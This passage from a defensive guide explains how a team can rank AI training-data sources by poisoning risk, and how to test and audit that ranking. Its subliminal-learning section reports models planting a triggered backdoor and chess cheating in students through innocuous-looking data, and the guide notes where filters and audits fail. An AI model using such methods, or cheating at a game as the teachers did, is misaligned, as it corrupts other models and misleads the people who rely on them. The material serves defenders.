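For the user ratings, the limits take 20 days, or 2 units at the prices above, and leave an expected loss of 6 units. The team should keep the ratings only if they improve the model by more than 8 units. If the contractor's examples already teach the model nearly everything the ratings would, dropping the ratings is cheaper and safer than protecting them.

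For the same reason, it makes sense to drop a source that the team can easily replace, such as an unofficial copy of a dataset that its publisher also offers with signed hashes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls avoiding unknown sources simple but effective. Dropping a source also makes sense when the only suitable check costs more than the data is worth, or when the supplier has concealed an incident and refuses an audit.

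The losses are harder to estimate than the savings. Konstantinov and Lampert's comparison shows that even doubtful sources can improve a model if the training method uses them cautiously. A broad crawl may contain most of the available text in a language with few books, and nothing else can replace it. Filtering out individual records causes similar losses. OWASP warns that anomaly detection can delete rare but valid examples, and *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, notes that a filter may remove more legitimate examples from some sources than from others. It adds that removing data does not prove that its supplier meant harm.

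Dropping one source also increases the influence of the rest. If the crawl supplies 100,000 articles on a disease and the encyclopedia supplies 300, dropping the crawl would leave far fewer articles to contradict false claims in the encyclopedia. Some of the dropped text may also remain in the training set, because other sites and datasets have copied it.

A team can often drop the most exposed part of a source and keep the rest. Suppose one day of programming would remove the comment sections from the crawled pages and cut the crawl's expected loss by 10%. That would reduce expected loss by 0.3 per day of work, as much as the contractor review and more than ten times as much as the 40-day check. The team would probably lose little good data, since Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of pages.

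## When the ranking misleads

The team's ranking of its sources and its plan for 32 days of work both depend on estimates of how likely an attack through each source is. Even careful estimates can become wrong, because attackers can react to what the team does and a source can change after the team has scored it.

### Attackers who switch sources

Suppose a successful attack through either of two sources would cause the same loss. The chance of success is 0.4 through the first source and 0.2 through the second. Each chance falls in proportion to the share of the team's effort spent on that source, so half the effort halves it and all the effort brings it to zero.

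An attacker who can choose between the sources will use the second if the team puts all its effort into the first. That allocation would make sense if attacks, like floods, did not adapt to defenses, because each hour spent on the first source removes twice as much risk as an hour spent on the second.

| Share of effort on the first source | Chance through the first | Chance through the second | Attacker's better option |
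|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Two-thirds | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Half | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The two-thirds split is the best the team can do. At that split, the attacker gains nothing by switching sources, and moving effort either way would make one source a better target.

The same thing could happen among the six sources. The limits on user ratings (E) reduce expected loss by 9 units. A successful attack through the contractor (D) causes a loss of 200 units, so if the limits led attackers to switch to the contractor and raised the chance of a successful attack there by 4.5 percentage points, the whole gain would disappear.

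A common formula in terrorism risk analysis multiplies threat (the chance that someone attacks), vulnerability (the chance that the attack succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that direct estimates of what an intelligent attacker will do can be ambiguous or wrong, because the attacker adapts. He recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis. His objection also applies to expected loss, because the "chance of a successful attack" combines threat and vulnerability.

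A ranking can become wrong when an attacker knows it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker who knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender may be ready for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. That leaves only the middle attack, so the two that the defender considered most likely have no chance of happening.

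Keeping the ranking secret helps, but the attacker can still do research. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would save 900,000 of those lives if an attack there succeeded, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 at either. Since B looks better to the attacker, a conventional analysis recommends defending only B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't:

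defend B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives saved on average

defend both: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives saved on average

If the attacker can learn very little, defending only B is correct. The right choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox suggest listing the plausible possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad.

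### Inspecting at random

Researchers call this kind of contest a security game. The defender commits to a plan for using limited guards or inspectors, expecting the attacker to observe the plan and pick the best target. The solution is usually a random schedule with carefully chosen odds.

Suppose the team can inspect only one of the two sources above each month, and an inspection stops any attack there. The team could roll a die, inspecting the first source on a 1 to 4 and the second on a 5 or 6. An attacker who knows the odds but not the roll has a 13.3% chance of success through either source, the same as with the best split of effort.

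Los Angeles International Airport has used such a system, called ARMOR, since 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomises the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that airport safety experts helped estimate what each side would gain or lose from an attack, and that the police kept using the system for ten years after evaluating it internally. Attacks on airports are so rare that the number prevented by the patrols is hard to measure, and a team guarding training data would have the same difficulty.

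A closer parallel is the auditing of hospital records. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that investigating the most harmful types of alert first is inadequate, because a dishonest employee can choose a violation whose alerts auditors rarely reach. Their method randomises the order in which auditors investigate the types of alert and caps the time spent on each type. In tests on hospital and credit card data, it clearly outperformed simpler methods that ignored how violators would react. They assumed that violators know the auditing policy, which probably overstates what most attackers know about a developer's checks.

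### When a plain ranking is good enough

Brown and Cox accept conventional risk analysis for hazards that occur at random. Some threats to training data behave much the same way. Honest mistakes don't move to another source when a team adds a check, and neither do vandals who deface an encyclopedia for fun. Website owners who feed nonsense to crawlers can usually do so only on their own sites.

Simple rules can also work against people who act deliberately but can't choose where. Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, studied offenders who decide only whether to break the rules where they already are, such as drivers parking without a permit. Calculating the ideal placement of inspectors can be extremely hard, but a simple method that assigns each inspector in turn to wherever they add the most benefit always achieves at least half of the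 best possible total. With one extra inspector, it does at least as well as the ideal placement of the original number. The method accounts for how offenders respond to the risk of a fine, so the result supports choosing checks by their benefit more than ranking sources by size of risk.

For each source, the team should ask whether an attacker it stops there could easily switch to another. A stranger on the internet could post on a web page, edit the encyclopedia or open an account to rate answers, so the team should plan for movement between A, B and E. A dishonest worker at the contractor has no special access to the other sources, so the ordinary ranking works fairly well for that risk.

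### Breaches and changes of owner

The contractor's scores assume that only the people who work there control its data. In spring 2026 an intruder got into Mercor, a real company of this type that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

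The two reports describe stolen data and don't mention altered training examples, so the breach is not a known case of poisoning. But stolen logins often let an intruder edit files as well as copy them, so a customer who read only the news could not have ruled out altered examples.

If this happened to the contractor in the example, signatures would be little reassurance, because an intruder with a worker's login could sign examples in that worker's name. The team should mark the integrity record "Not examined" for every batch since the earliest date the intruder could have got in. D's four scores would then total between 7 and 11 instead of exactly 7. If the team also raised its estimate of the chance of an attack from 3% to 8%, D's expected loss would rise from 6 to 16. D would then rank above the user ratings, which had an expected loss of 15 before any checks.

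A change of owner can have the same effect without anyone breaking the law. Lapsed web domains are the best-documented case, but companies and datasets change hands too. Suppose another firm buys the publisher of the court opinions (F) and stops requiring two editors to approve each change. The archive the team already holds would be unaffected, because its hash would still match. New deliveries should then have a write-access score of about 3 instead of 1, but they would arrive under the same name and perhaps with the same signing key.

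The warning signs are mostly administrative, such as a new signing key, a transferred domain or different staff. A team may miss them unless the contract requires the supplier to report breaches and sales promptly. For public sources with no contract, the team has to check domain records and announcements itself.

### Poor sources inside good collections

Bad data can also arrive inside a collection that scores well. Suppose a university compiles 200,000 science documents, and the two named editors who control the collection take 3% of them from an open forum without reading them. The university signs the documents and never changes them, so the collection seems to deserve excellent scores. Anything a stranger planted on the forum also carries the university's signature and passes every hash check.

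The NSA and its partners warn that data compiled by third parties may contain inaccurate material, by accident or by design, and that the damage can spread from models trained on the data to other models built on them. Li and colleagues traced leaked mathematics questions through several datasets, which shows that material does spread this way, although nobody had planted the questions.

It is much easier to find the poor source than the poison. If the forum's 6,000 documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100 documents from the whole collection has these chances:

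at least one forum document: 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

at least one poisoned document: 1 − 0.99875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 12%

A reader would recognise a forum post more easily than a well-disguised falsehood, so the team can read a sample of a new collection to find out where its documents came from, even if it can't find poisoned ones that way.

Under the rule for mixed sources, the university's collection then scores 5 for write access, like the forum, unless someone reviewed each forum document before it was added or the team can separate those documents from the rest.

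### Shared suppliers and tools

Attackers were able to breach Mercor without targeting it specifically, because someone had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Mercor called itself "one of thousands" of organisations affected, and security researchers told reporters that the code was designed to collect passwords and other credentials on a large scale. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* traced the LiteLLM breach to a compromised security scanner.

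Buying examples from two contractors spreads risk less if both use the same tool. Suppose each contractor has a 3% chance of a breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. But if 2 of those 3 percentage points come from a shared tool whose failure breaches both contractors at once, the chance of a double breach is about 2%, roughly 22 times as high.

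The expected number of breaches is the same in both cases, so a ranking by expected loss would not change. The difference matters when the team relies on one contractor to check the other. If it compares their answers to find suspicious examples, a single intruder could make both sets agree. Cox criticises the multiplication formula partly because it leaves out correlations like this and produces risks that a team can't simply add up.

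To fix this, the team should first record in the inventory which companies store or process each source's data and the main software they use, then look for names that appear more than once. Anyone who can change a shared tool may be able to change every source that depends on it, so the tool should have its own entry. Sherman raises the same concern about suppliers, asking whether some types of AI data come from too few companies. The inventory should also include the team's own software. If one program downloads A, B and C, a compromised version could alter all three, whatever their individual scores.

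The team can't realistically avoid every shared tool, and an obscure alternative may have fewer people looking for flaws. But the team can at least avoid using the same tool for a source and for checking it.

### Attackers who earn trust first

The contractor has a perfect integrity record over 24 months. In a well-known attack on open-source software, someone built up a good record for longer than that before abusing it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes a person using the name Jia Tan, who contributed diligently for over two years to xz, a library for compressing files. The project eventually made Jia Tan a maintainer, with the power to change the code directly. Jia Tan then installed a carefully hidden backdoor that affected remote logins on several versions of the Linux operating system. (A software backdoor lets an intruder into a computer, unlike the planted model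 behaviours discussed so far.)

An audit at any point before the attack would have found useful work. The record was accurate, but the person behind it was waiting to attack. A contractor's worker could use the same tactic. If 50 workers share a file of 10,000 examples equally, each writes 200, so one worker could easily include a few dozen bad examples among the good ones.

A good record should therefore never exempt anyone from other controls. Many organisations instead promote reliable contributors to positions where nobody reviews their work. In the contractor's case, two-person review should apply to the most experienced worker as well as the newest. The team should also watch for changes in what each worker can do, because it can see those changes but can't see intentions. When a worker gains the power to approve examples, a clean record from before the promotion is weak evidence of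 how they will use that power.

Few attackers will spend two years preparing, so this mainly concerns teams whose models would interest a government or a well-funded criminal group. Other teams can still treat a source's long clean record as decent evidence that careless or impatient attackers haven't compromised it.

### Harm in data that looks clean

The failures so far leave something that a sufficiently careful reader might notice, such as a false claim or a strange example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect with no such sign. They called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment:

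1. The experimenters instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They had it write sequences of numbers.
3. They removed any output that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They asked the student about its preferences, and it now favoured owls too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals and 10,000 number sequences per teacher. In one case, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%. But when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the share never exceeded about 13%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small add-on.

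The teacher and student normally have to come from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a model from the Qwen family to count letters, then trained students on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. Another copy of the same Qwen model improved from 27% to 60% accuracy at counting letters in the best setting. Nemotron, a model from a different family, scored 9.8% before the training and 9.5% after.

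Blank and colleagues propose that an instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal calculations, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. In their account, a student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which also makes it love owls if it is the same model as the teacher. A different model represents owls differently, so training on the numbers doesn't give it that preference. Dubiński and colleagues found that a single shift of this kind could not fully reproduce the more complex skills their students had learned.

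The same researchers transferred a backdoor as well as the harmless preference for owls. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on about 90,000 number sequences, students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with such names and to none of the others. In another test, a teacher that cheated at computer chess passed on this behavior through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without this training.

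Both of those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which an ordinary dataset doesn't contain. When a student saw only the numbers, the backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. The researchers present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and leave open how much it matters in commercial training.

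Ordinary prose can also pass traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that loved a certain animal to paraphrase text, then strictly filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training student models on the rest increased their preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference increased even when the text contradicted it.

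If reading the data doesn't help, a team could try to calculate which examples caused the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested three methods for doing this on three models. The best method sometimes worked well. In one model taught to prefer dogs, the 10% of tokens that the method ranked highest produced the whole effect. It worked less well for elephants in the same model, and the researchers found no consistent explanation. A more reliable method compares teacher models with different preferences, but a defender who doesn't know what an attacker planted would rarely have those models.

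For a ranking, provenance therefore has to include the model that wrote the text. A team is most exposed when it fine-tunes an open model on examples written by another copy of that model. In the running example, the team trains its model from scratch, so no outside chatbot shares its base, and the examples that the contractor's workers may have copied from a chatbot are less worrying on this account. Those examples may still pose some risk, because Draganov and colleagues produced a related effect that crossed between model families. Where possible, a team should still choose a generating model with a different base from its own, and list that model as a parent of the data.

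### The objection to trusting domains

NSA and its partners object more generally to judging sources. For web-crawled data, they call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommend relying on agreement among many sites instead.

The criticism is fair for a simple list of approved websites. Such lists often reflect reputation, and nobody can assess millions of domains one by one. Written tests like those in the four exposure scales make the judgements less ad hoc, because two people can apply the same test and discuss why they disagree. The judgements are still not sufficient, because a breach or a patient attacker can defeat them. The agencies' advice also requires such judgements, since they tell organisations in the same information sheet to use only authoritative sources where possible.

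An attacker can fake agreement among sites for very little money. Suppose a domain costs $15 a year and a team accepts a claim only if three sites publish it. An attacker can meet that requirement for $45, plus almost nothing for writing the false text. Raising the requirement to 20 sites increases the attacker's bill to only $300, but makes the team reject many more true claims.

The rule would be much stronger if it counted independent owners instead of addresses, but domain records often hide the owner. To decide which sites are independent, the team has to judge their origin and control, which is the kind of judgement the agencies wanted to avoid. Agreement works best as an addition to source scores. For example, a team could require three sites that existed before the topic was in the news, at least one of them with a write-access score of 3 or better.

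### A minimum standard, random audits and model checks

One way to address all these failures is to require basic protection for every source, however safe it looks. Sherman's "Know Your Supplier" rule is one such standard. For the six sources, it might require a named contact, a stored hash, a list of parents and shared tools, and a promise to report breaches or a change of owner. Public sources come with no such promise, so the team would have to monitor them itself.

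The standard would help most with breaches, hidden parents and shared tools. If it took one day per source, the team would have 26 of its 32 days left. It would still have time for the checks on C, B and E but not for the ten-day review at the contractor, so the expected loss removed would fall from 14.8 to 11.8. The standard is therefore worth its six days only if it prevents more than 3 units of loss that the ranking overlooks. That seems plausible when one source has a loss of 200, because lowering its chance of attack by just over 1.5 percentage points would be enough. But this is still a guess, and a team could reasonably begin with the two fine-tuning sources.

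Random audits help against attackers who look for whatever the team ignores. If the team picks one of the six sources at random each month, even the court opinions have an 89% chance of at least one audit in a year. The audits can also measure how often the ranking is wrong. They deter people who have something to lose, such as a contractor's worker who could be fired, but a stranger with a throwaway account risks almost nothing. Audits also don't help against harm that the auditors can't see in the data.

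For that kind of harm, the remaining option is to test the trained model, which doesn't depend on knowing the route the data took. Draganov and colleagues asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge raised an alarm in every test of a model with a planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. If those rates held generally and 5% of models were poisoned, only about 15% of the alarms would be real.

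The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger, and an automated auditing program barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Model checks are therefore a reasonable safeguard against broad changes in behaviour but a weak one against backdoors. Because of the false alarms, a team that gets a positive result should investigate its fine-tuning data before discarding any source.

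## Testing the ranking and keeping it current

Scoring the sources, estimating losses and comparing checks takes days. A team could instead follow a rule that takes minutes, such as first checking the sources that strangers can write to. The ranking is worth the extra work only if it helps the team find more real problems, or more harmful ones, for the same amount of inspection. Software security teams face the same question when they decide which flaws to fix, and they have measures for answering it.

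### Coverage, efficiency and effort

The measures come from work on EPSS, the exploit-prediction system for software flaws. FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, a page by the association of security teams that publishes the scores, defines three of them:

- Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects for fixing.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selected.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

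*Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that develops EPSS, gives the most recent full set of figures. It compares EPSS with a rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher on CVSS, the severity scale.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Coverage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% | 1.5 |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | about the same | 47% | 12 |

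A random choice would score 1 in the last column, because a random half of the flaws would include about half of the exploited ones. The CVSS rule catches three-quarters of the exploited flaws mainly because it selects half of all flaws.

EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The company did not include coverage or efficiency in that announcement.

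Efficiency depends heavily on what counts as a real problem. In the 2025 test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, EPSS had 40% coverage and 0.83% efficiency, compared with 12.5% and 0.26% for CVSS. EPSS looks far less efficient there than in Empirical Security's figures, mainly because the researchers counted only the 40 flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, whereas the company sees attempts against about 12,000 flaws a month. Both systems missed the same 21 of the 40 flaws.

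### An example with 60 sources

Suppose a large developer has 60 data sources and time to inspect 12 a year. To test its ranking, it inspects all 60 once and finds problems in 8. It then works out which of those 8 it would have found if it had used each ranking rule to choose 12 sources to inspect.

| Rule | Problem sources caught | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by expected loss | 6 | 75% | 50% |
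| Worst write-access score first | 3 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Random choice | 1.6 on average | 20% | 13% |

The ranking caught twice as many problem sources as the write-access rule, but that could still be luck. Suppose both rules caught the same 2 sources, the ranking alone caught another 4, and the write-access rule alone caught 1 more. If the rules were equally good, either one would be equally likely to catch each of the 5 sources that only one rule caught, and the ranking would catch at least 4 of them about 19% of the time.

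Ties can also change how many problem sources an inspection finds. If 20 sources score 5 for write access and 5 of them have problems, the score alone doesn't determine which 12 to inspect. Choosing 12 at random would catch 12 × 5 ÷ 20 = 3 on average, but the best choice would catch all 5 and the worst none. Martinuz and Ceravolo recommend reporting that range along with the tie-breaking rule.

Counting problems also treats them as equally harmful. Suppose one of the problems that only the ranking caught would have caused a loss of 200, and each of the others a loss of 10. The total is 270, of which the ranking caught 250 (93%) and the write-access rule 30 (11%). A ranking by expected loss could catch fewer problems than a simpler rule and still be better. But a single large loss decides the result when problems are weighted by loss, so the developer should report coverage by both count and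 loss.

### Too few known attacks

Few teams can inspect everything, and they can't rely on recorded attacks as EPSS does, because training data has few confirmed poisonings. Lambros and Wilson (2026) ran into this shortage in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, when they tested a list of security risks that practitioners rank by vote. They compared the votes with 6,639 labelled incidents and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20, with a plausible range of −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

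For data and model poisoning, the researchers could not estimate how many incidents their method missed, so they ranked that risk using only the votes, which came from about 29 people. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the project behind the list, call the expert ranking robust because four other AI models did no better at labelling the incidents. That result supports the accuracy of the labels more than the robustness of the expert ranking.

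EPSS also has an easier outcome to predict, since FIRST counts attempts to exploit a flaw whether or not they succeed. A team could likewise count attempts on its sources, such as groups of fake accounts. For everything else, it needs tests that don't require waiting for an attack.

### Marked records

One test uses harmless records that the team can recognise later. The team makes an isolated copy of each route into training, adds the marked records, runs the usual processing and counts how many remain. Nothing in the copy should reach a model. Afterwards, the team searches the real training set to confirm that it contains no marked records.

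The test of planted comments by Graf and colleagues worked this way. After text extraction, the pages went through three filters:

- 28.8% passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition.
- 40.4% of those passed the English-language filter.
- 47.1% of the rest passed the quality filter.

These rates multiply to give the overall 5.5%. They also show how much protection comes from filters that nobody designed for security. If a developer dropped the language filter to train a multilingual model and the other rates stayed the same, survival would rise to 0.288 × 0.471, or about 13.6%.

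The team should run ordinary records through the same route and compare their survival rate with that of the planted records. If the rates are similar, as they were in that experiment and in the test of faulty code by Zhang and colleagues, the filters are not selectively removing what strangers planted.

The marks should resemble normal content for the source. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes hidden marks that help authors find out whether a model trained on their work. It warns that duplicate removal can delete a sequence repeated many times. A team that planted one sentence 400 times might therefore overrate its filters. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead uses differently worded passages about an invented fact. If 22 of 400 such records survived, the estimated survival rate would be 5.5%, with a plausible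 range of roughly 3% to 8%.

The test differs by source. For the court opinions (F), the team changes a word in copies of some opinions, and the hash check should reject every changed copy. If any copy passes, F's excellent scores are wrong. For the contractor (D), the team adds marked examples to a copy of a batch before review and counts how many the reviewers approve. Both tests measure whether bad data would get through, but not how likely anyone is to send it.

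### Random audits

Inspecting only the highest-ranked sources cannot uncover risky sources that were ranked too low. If the developer with 60 sources inspects only the top 12, it will find problems only there, and the ranking will look perfect even if some of the other 48 have problems too.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes two kinds of audit run by the US Internal Revenue Service. Operational audits aim to collect money from people who have underpaid. A separate research programme audits a random sample from every class of taxpayer, because targeted audits alone would give a biased estimate of how many people underpay. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas of known evasion. A team can audit most data without burdening the supplier, but the audits still take days of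 work.

Suppose the developer inspects its top 12 sources and finds 6 problems, then inspects 8 of the other 48 at random and finds 1. Each random audit stands for 6 sources, so:

estimated problems missed = 1 × 48 ÷ 8 = 6

estimated coverage = 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50%

This estimate is rough. Finding 1 problem in 8 audits is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 21 problem sources among the 48, so the true coverage could be between 22% and 86%. Pooling several years of random audits would narrow the range, as long as the sources and the scoring had not changed much. The developer must keep the random results separate from the targeted ones, because combining them would bias the estimate.

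### Checking past incidents

When a problem comes to light without an audit, the team can check whether it had already ranked the affected source high. This check is valid only if it uses scores from before the incident. For example, the false ratings found in E helped to produce E's integrity score, so counting them as a success for the ranking would be circular.

FIRST avoids this mistake by reconstructing what it knew at an earlier date. It trains EPSS on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then tests the predictions on the two months since. The dates matter because scores can change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days. Anyone who used the later score to judge a decision made in the first week would credit EPSS with a prediction it hadn't yet made.

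A team can do the same only if it saves dated copies of its scores. Even then, people find more incidents in the sources they watch most, so a good result from this test is weaker evidence than one from random audits.

### Whether two scorers agree

A ranking is also unreliable if it depends on who did the scoring. To find out, two people should score the same sources separately, using the same documents, and compare their answers before discussing them. They can report the share of identical scores and also kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

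kappa = (share identical − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

Each person gives 24 exposure scores across the six sources. If the two people's scores match on 17 of them (70.8%) and chance alone would produce 30% agreement, kappa is (0.708 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 0.58.

Raters agree with each other much less when the questions are vague. In *Farsight* (2024), raters said how strongly they agreed that a possible harm from an AI application was likely and that it was severe. Average kappa between raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, even though the calculation gave partial credit for near misses.

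In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) used written criteria instead. Two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two AI software projects from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical in 60% of cases (kappa 0.41) and differed by more than one point only once. They disagreed mostly where documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone followed it. In unclear cases, the researchers assumed the weaker control. A team could make the same assumption about a contractor that promises two-person review but can't show any approvals.

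Agreement was higher still in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), where people who applied a detailed rubric to 25 threats against a payment system chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and broad bands hide small differences in the underlying scores.

Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* reports a survey of 196 people who use CVSS. For each of the five flaws tested, they split about 60 to 40 on whether it affected anything beyond the vulnerable component, which is close to no agreement. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. People who knew what the official documentation said did better, but about 30% had never consulted it. Having scorers reread the tests before each round is therefore probably more useful than looking for more senior scorers.

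Some disagreements don't affect the order. If one person scores the image links (C) at 4 for write access and the other at 5, C's total is 14 or 15, and it ranks third by that method either way. But the contractor's rank depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack, so the two people should each estimate the chances and losses independently as well. Close agreement would not show that their estimates are right.

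### When to score again

The team should rescore a source as soon as it learns of an event that could change the answer.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A source or its publisher gets a new owner | Provenance and write access |
| A site changes who can edit or who reviews edits | Write access and rate of change |
| A domain on a list of links expires | Write access, rate of change and integrity record |
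| The team adds, removes or loosens a processing stage | The chance of a successful attack, after a new marked-record test |
| The team raises a source's sampling weight, so training repeats it more often | The loss |
| A supplier has a security incident | The integrity record of every source that the supplier handles |

For each event, the team should record when it happened, when someone noticed and when the new scores took effect. If a domain expired in March and nobody noticed until September, any images downloaded from it in those six months need checking.

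Some changes happen without an obvious event. Empirical Security reports that version 3 of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years after starting well. A full rescoring once a year, and before any large training run, would catch gradual changes that the table misses.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs enough evidence to repeat the scoring, not just a finished table. Huang and colleagues make this possible by fixing the version of the project that they assess, linking each result to a file that others can inspect, and saving the scoring rules as a numbered version. For data sources, the auditor should ask for:

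- the inventory, with the date and hash of each stored copy
- the document or test result behind every score
- both scorers' original answers, from before they compared them
- every version of the scales, loss estimates and tie-breaking rules
- the results of marked-record tests and random audits, including those that found nothing, and how the team made the random choice
- the log of events that led to rescoring
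- the days of work spent on each source, with reasons for any departure from the plan.

The auditor can then pick a few scores and work them out again from the evidence.

A ranking that gives nearly every source the same score is of little use, though it may result from an honest mistake. When Huang and colleagues tried a rule that based each result on the weakest control, all five of their projects got the worst possible total, and improving some of the controls made no difference. They suggest that a rule is too strict if it puts more than about 90% of results in the worst category for most projects.

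Other signs suggest more clearly that a ranking is kept for show. The scores may be dated after the budget they supposedly guided, or stay the same for years while suppliers change owners. The two scorers' notes may match word for word. A team with dozens of sources may never have marked one "Not examined", or its random audits may always pick the sources that are easiest to inspect. Comparing the ranking with the team's timesheets is the most telling check. If people still spend their time on the same sources as before the ranking existed, and nobody has written down why, the ranking probably isn't guiding their work.
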